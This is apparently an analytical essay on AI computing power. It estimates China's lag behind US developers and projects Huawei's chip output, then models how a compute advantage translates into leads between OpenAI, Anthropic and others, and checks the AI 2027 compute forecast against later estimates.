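Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, which corresponds to a lag of 10 to 13 months at recent growth rates. Horinger's disadvantage against Colossus 2 corresponds to a lag of 12 to 15 months. If Chinese models are closer behind than this, something other than computing power must be helping them.

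Chinese developers may have more computing power than China's chip production suggests. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using them remotely through a company in Thailand. The accusation is not proof, but Stanciuc points out that Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a strong Chinese model is weak evidence of how well Huawei's chips work.

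Published research also saves compute, because developers who read about a successful method can skip the experiments that failed. The spending figures from Denain and Wu fit this explanation, since final training runs took a larger share of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai than at OpenAI. At those shares, MiniMax could pay for a final run more than twice as large as OpenAI's with the same R&D compute budget. This evidence is weak, since it covers two small companies that may have run fewer experiments because they had less money.

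Chinese developers might also be more efficient in their own right. Epoch AI notes that scarce computing gives them a strong reason to get more out of each chip. But Mertens's results suggest that special techniques matter little at the frontier, so this explanation may fit smaller models better.

Another method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves some of the work of finding good training data and teaching a model to reason, but the developer still has to pay for pre-training. Because distillation depends on access to a better model, it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. Outsiders can't easily judge how much it contributed to any Chinese model, because developers rarely disclose all the sources of their training data.

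Benchmarks can make the lag look shorter than it is. Fogelson and colleagues showed that scores converge on any test with a maximum, so Kimi K3's results are consistent with a much larger gap on long, difficult work. This convergence also affects comparisons between American models, and it would not explain why a Chinese model does well on a test where scores are still far from the maximum.

### Whether the gap will widen

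Chinese production will probably fall further behind before it starts to catch up. Epoch AI modeled Huawei's output from the expected supply of memory:

| Year and assumption | Huawei, in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | 11% |
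| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The scenario in the third row would require smuggling more than $40 billion of memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible. The last row compares Huawei's output in 2030 with Nvidia's expected output in 2028. If Nvidia's output grew by even 40% a year after 2028, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 6–9% of Nvidia's.

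More memory will not be enough, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the first advantage to shrink by 2028 and the second to grow:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The gap is smaller for work that depends on reading memory quickly, such as serving AI agents. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would reach about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

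The gap between the largest Chinese and US training sites should also widen. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have about 3.7 million. Horinger would then have 4% of the largest site's computing capacity, down from 7%. A bigger Chinese site could narrow the gap, but it would need a large part of Huawei's yearly output.

A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States in both computing power and AI capabilities after 2030, because by then China might have its own EUV machines and American developers might be short of electricity. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely before 2030. The electricity argument is more doubtful, since Dylan Patel does not expect power to be the limit in the United States.

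Huawei also plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. Export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. Huawei is starting with phone chips and plans to use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. Both layers have to work, so defects matter even more. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of stacked phone chips would work, but only 1% of stacked 800-square-millimeter chips would. Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips in 2028, with much denser circuits.

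American policy could change China's chip supply sooner than new factories could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sale would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output.

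The lag in months could also grow even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same. If growth in the leaders' training compute slowed to 1.4-fold a year while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a ninefold disadvantage in compute would put a follower 18 months behind instead of 10 to 13. The follower's own computing power would also be growing more slowly, so it would take longer to match each older American model.

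## Whether the developer with the most compute gets there first

The leading American developers are much closer to one another in computing power than to China's. Suppose a major leap in capability requires a fixed amount of compute, and two developers increase their compute at the same yearly rate. The larger developer's lead in years is then the logarithm of their compute ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, which is the same formula that gives the Chinese lag.

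Take a developer with 1.7 times as much compute as its rival, close to OpenAI's advantage over Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of 2025. If both grow fourfold a year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, the lead is:

ln(1.7) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 0.38 years ≈ 5 months

If compute growth slows to 1.4-fold a year, roughly the rate that better chips would provide on a flat budget, the same advantage amounts to a 19-month lead. An existing lead lasts longer in a slowdown because the rival takes longer to add the chips it lacks.

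### Better algorithms and unequal growth

Better algorithms reduce the compute that the leap requires. If both developers' algorithms improve threefold a year, their effective compute grows 12-fold a year instead of fourfold, and the lead shrinks from 5 months to 3. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, the same improvement in algorithms makes effective compute grow 4.2-fold, and the lead shrinks from 19 months to 4.

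By this calculation, a slowdown would hardly affect the race, but algorithms would probably also improve more slowly if developers had fewer new chips for experiments. Under the rule that Whitfill and colleagues used for time horizons, if compute grows 1.4-fold a year, algorithms improve about 1.38-fold (1.4^0.95). Effective compute then grows 1.93-fold a year, and the lead is 10 months.

| Yearly growth | Lead with 1.5× the compute (OpenAI over Anthropic) | Lead with 1.7× | Lead with 2.7× (OpenAI over SpaceXAI) |
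|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4×, algorithms unchanged | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Compute 1.4×, algorithms unchanged | 14 months | 19 months | 35 months |
| Compute 4×, algorithms 3× | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| Compute 1.4×, algorithms 3× | 3 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Compute 1.4×, algorithms 1.38× | 7 months | 10 months | 18 months |

These figures assume that the two developers grow equally fast and use their chips equally well. They also leave out copying.

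Growth has not been equal. Anthropic's spending on compute rises about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If their computing power grew in the same proportion, Anthropic would make up OpenAI's advantage from the end of 2025 after:

ln(1.46) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.3 years

On these trends, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in compute in spring 2027, slightly earlier than a comparison of their spending suggests. OpenAI would therefore have more compute for a leap in 2026, and Anthropic would have more for one in 2028.

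### The ranking in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026 with a score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had been third in computing power, with about two-thirds as much as OpenAI. Google DeepMind was nearly level with OpenAI in computing power, and Meta and SpaceXAI were fourth and fifth. None of these three held the record before or after Fable's release. In May, Epoch AI thought DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, and described Meta as spending heavily to catch up.

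So the developer with the most compute came second in capability, and the top two were both among the three with the most compute. Five cases are too few to prove much. If compute had no effect on capability, the top two would still both come from those three 30% of the time. The other three developers would fit their compute best if Google ranked third in capability, Meta fourth and SpaceXAI fifth. Even then, 14 of the 120 possible rankings of the five developers (12%) would match the order by compute at least as well as this one.

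The comparison also uses compute figures from almost a year before the models came out. Anthropic's spending has grown faster than OpenAI's since then, so Anthropic had probably narrowed the gap before it finished Fable 5.2.

An ordinary gap between releases can also hide or reverse OpenAI's compute advantage, which gives it a lead of about two months in the simple model with improving algorithms. For example, OpenAI released Astra 67 days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

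An advantage of this size would also be hard to see in test results. Under a well-known scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, as Fogelson and colleagues calculate. With 1.5 times as much compute, errors would fall by:

1 − 1.5^(−ln 2 ÷ ln 90) ≈ 6%

A developer with slightly better training methods could make up that difference.

### How much computing power goes to research

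A developer's total compute includes the chips that serve its users, which do not directly help it train a better model. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on R&D compute, made up of $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research. Press reports put research compute at $1 billion, but that was one year's share of a cost OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years and doubled the figure. The figures came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

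Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. It derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, and it calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

| | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |
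| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

If these shares also applied to the chips each company had at the end of 2025, their research capacity was closer than their totals:

OpenAI: 1.74 million × 50% ≈ 870,000 H100-equivalents

Anthropic: 1.19 million × 60% ≈ 710,000 H100-equivalents

OpenAI's advantage falls from about 1.5-fold to 1.2-fold. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold, that is worth about four weeks.

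The gap is larger when measured by spending over all of 2025. Half of OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill is about $8.2 billion, twice what Anthropic spent on R&D compute. Models released in early 2026 depended partly on experiments from 2025, so the twofold gap may be the better guide for them.

Research and inference are also becoming harder to separate, because researchers now use large amounts of inference themselves. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That growth cannot last long, since a year of it would be a 4,096-fold increase. But a developer whose agents do much of its research needs fast chips for inference as well as training.

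Outsiders may soon have better figures on how developers allocate compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this information and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these measurements.

### Users and researchers want the same chips

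Anthropic had to ration its service in 2026 because demand grew faster than its computing power. In May, Dario Amodei said the company could grow 80-fold that year, which had greatly increased its need for compute, according to a New York Times article that Parekh quotes. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that when Anthropic limited use at busy times, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits. A developer with spare chips can win customers from one without them, even if its model is no better.

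Renting Colossus 1 did not end the shortage. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini, according to the analyst Nick Patience. Some of these limits come from the plans customers buy, and heavy coding use reaches a limit sooner than ordinary chat. The survey therefore overstates how many customers Anthropic turned away for lack of chips, but the difference from its competitors is large.

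Anthropic could have served more people by giving its researchers less compute, which would be tempting given how much revenue users bring in. According to Forlini, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If half of that compute served users, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about $4.10. OpenAI earned about $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent $1.8 billion on inference, or about $2.10 in revenue per dollar of inference.

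A developer short of chips might therefore give up about $4 of revenue for each dollar of compute it keeps for research. The cost is probably lower, since the developer would first cut the service that earns least. Anthropic's revenue also looks higher than OpenAI's for the same sales, because when a cloud company sells access to their models, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its share.

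Scheduling can recover some of the lost research time. A source told Axios that Anthropic plans its training around the busiest hours. Suppose that users need 60% of a developer's chips for half the day and 30% for the other half. If the developer reserves 60% for users all day, researchers get 40%. Letting researchers use the idle chips at quiet times raises their average share to 55%, over a third more. The idle chips suit small experiments better than a large training run, which needs a steady supply.

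### Better methods and borrowed ones

In the model, greater efficiency has the same effect as extra chips. If Anthropic got 1.5 times as much from each training operation, it would cancel OpenAI's advantage in total computing power. Mertens attributed most performance differences at the frontier to training compute, but the small share due to other factors could still decide a race between developers this close in size. A slowdown would make an advantage in either chips or methods take longer to overcome, so it would not favor the developer with more chips over the one with better methods.

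A larger total does not guarantee a larger training run either, as OpenAI's smaller run for GPT-5 showed.

A competitor can also save compute by copying methods that others have tested. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a follower that could skip every experiment could in principle repeat those runs with about a tenth of the budget. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs.

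MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs is weaker evidence of such savings than it looks, because much of the difference from OpenAI comes from its video models. Without them, its share was about 12%, close to OpenAI's and Z.ai's. That figure is somewhat too low, because Denain and Wu could not remove the cost of the video models' experiments from total spending.

Copying earlier advances can keep a smaller developer close enough to make the next breakthrough itself, although no developer can be first to a breakthrough by copying it.

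### When the chips start running

The formula assumes smooth growth, but developers add computing power in large blocks. By renting Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 276,000 H100s, Anthropic added 23% to the computing power it had at the end of 2025. At fourfold growth a year, an increase of that size normally takes about two months.

Installation times vary too. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that new chips took about three months to install. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI. A developer could gain or lose as much time on installation as OpenAI gains from its advantage in computing power.

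Some suppliers may not deliver at all. Patience reports that Lambda has missed its deadline to lease a building, so Anthropic may end their contract. Up to $44.6 billion of Anthropic's contracts with Nscale depend on financing that nobody has yet provided. Investors demand interest of about 15% on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, a sign that they see a real risk of default. Developers that rely on such companies are more exposed to delays than Google, which owns its data centers.

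A simple calculation shows how such delays affect the odds. Suppose that late buildings and failed runs move each developer's date for the leap by a random amount, with a standard deviation of three or six months. The chance that a developer with 1.5 times its rival's compute gets there first is then:

| Yearly growth | Lead from compute | Three-month deviation | Six-month deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
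| Compute 4×, algorithms 3× | 2 months | 68% | 59% |
| Compute 1.4×, algorithms 3× | 3.4 months | 79% | 66% |
| Compute 1.4×, algorithms 1.38× | 7.4 months | 96% | 81% |

The assumed deviations are only illustrative, and the table treats the developers as equally efficient. But it shows that a modest compute advantage helps only a little while growth is fast. In a slowdown, the same advantage could matter much more, because a construction delay would still set a developer back by months, while a rival with fewer chips would need longer to catch up.

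### From revenue to compute

A successful model earns money that its developer can spend on more chips. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which in turn produces better AI. Anthropic's accounts show how quickly this can happen:

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
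| First quarter of 2025 | $376 million | about $940 million | $2.51 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $0.58 |

Parekh takes the cost ratios for the first two quarters from the company's prospectus, and *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports the third-quarter revenue. In early 2025, investors paid for most of Anthropic's compute, but just over a year later its revenue was twice its compute costs.

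Anthropic's coding agents became useful enough to sell widely in late 2025, when the company had less computing power than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reached $65 billion by the end of July. In May, it agreed to rent Colossus 1. Capability therefore led to more compute, just as compute led to more capability, so a strong match between developers' rankings on the two would not prove that compute had caused the lead.

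Investors add to the effect by paying for chips before the revenue arrives. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised about $81.3 billion more when it sold shares to the public in November. That sale alone would pay for two years of compute at its third-quarter rate. Its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 is a poor guide to how much it can buy, because $72.4 billion of the loss came from a change in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash.

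But it takes time to turn money into computing power. A developer whose revenue jumps can get chips within months only if another company has some to rent, and Anthropic paid well above the usual price to rent SpaceX's. Google and Meta depend less on this loop because their advertising businesses can pay for chips even when their models sell poorly.

The loop can also slow down quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew about 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 45% from the second to the third, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors, including Astra, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. He thought growth was probably picking up again in the fourth quarter.

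A longer fall in revenue would be more serious, because most of Anthropic's customers can leave while its largest bills stay fixed. Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute. According to Axios, he has indicated that he would rather lose some customers for a while than risk buying too much. A developer that orders a lot of compute may have to cut research if revenue is lower than expected, though ordering less could leave it behind in a boom.

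### What AI 2027 predicted

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. A supplement, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, predicted what share of the world's AI computing power each leading developer would use by the end of 2027. The third column below assumes that each share grows at a steady rate. The fourth shows Epoch AI's estimates divided by the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025.

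| Developer | Dean's estimate, end of 2024 | Forecast path, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate, end of 2025 | Forecast, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 5.6% | 6.0% | 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 4% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 2% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 12% |

The forecast did well in its first year. Each developer's share was within one percentage point of the prediction, and the five developers together had 31% of the total, compared with a predicted 30%. Counting only the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running, each of Epoch AI's share estimates would be a quarter higher, and compute would be more concentrated than predicted. Dean also expected the leading company to spend $16 billion on compute in 2025, close to OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion.

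The prediction about OpenAI and Anthropic has been less accurate. Dean predicted that OpenAI's advantage would grow from about 1.3-fold at the end of 2024 to 1.8-fold three years later. Epoch AI estimates that it shrank from 1.8-fold to 1.5-fold in 2025, and Anthropic's spending has grown faster since then. Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would be the leader in 2027, so the predicted growth was partly a choice of scenario.

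SpaceXAI's predicted share of 12% also looks doubtful. Dean expected it to use all the chips it owned to reach the frontier, but SpaceX has rented a large part of them to Anthropic. SpaceX found that it could earn more from some of its chips by renting them out.

Dean's largest error was about how developers use their chips. He expected the leading company to use about 40% of its compute for training runs and 30% for serving users in 2025. OpenAI actually used about half for users, and its final training runs probably took far less than 40%. Dean also predicted a training run of 4e27 FLOP by February 2026, about four times the compute estimated for Astra, which OpenAI finished later that year. He was nearly right about OpenAI's total compute, but that did not help him predict the models it would train.

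The world's stock of chips has also grown faster than Dean expected, recently by 2.6-fold a year compared with the 2.25-fold he predicted. At the faster rate, it would reach about 135 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, compared with the 100 million Dean predicted.

If OpenAI had 12 GW by then, and its chips did 35% more work per watt each year, it would have about 20 million H100-equivalents. That is almost exactly the number Dean predicted, but only 15% of the world's total instead of 20%.
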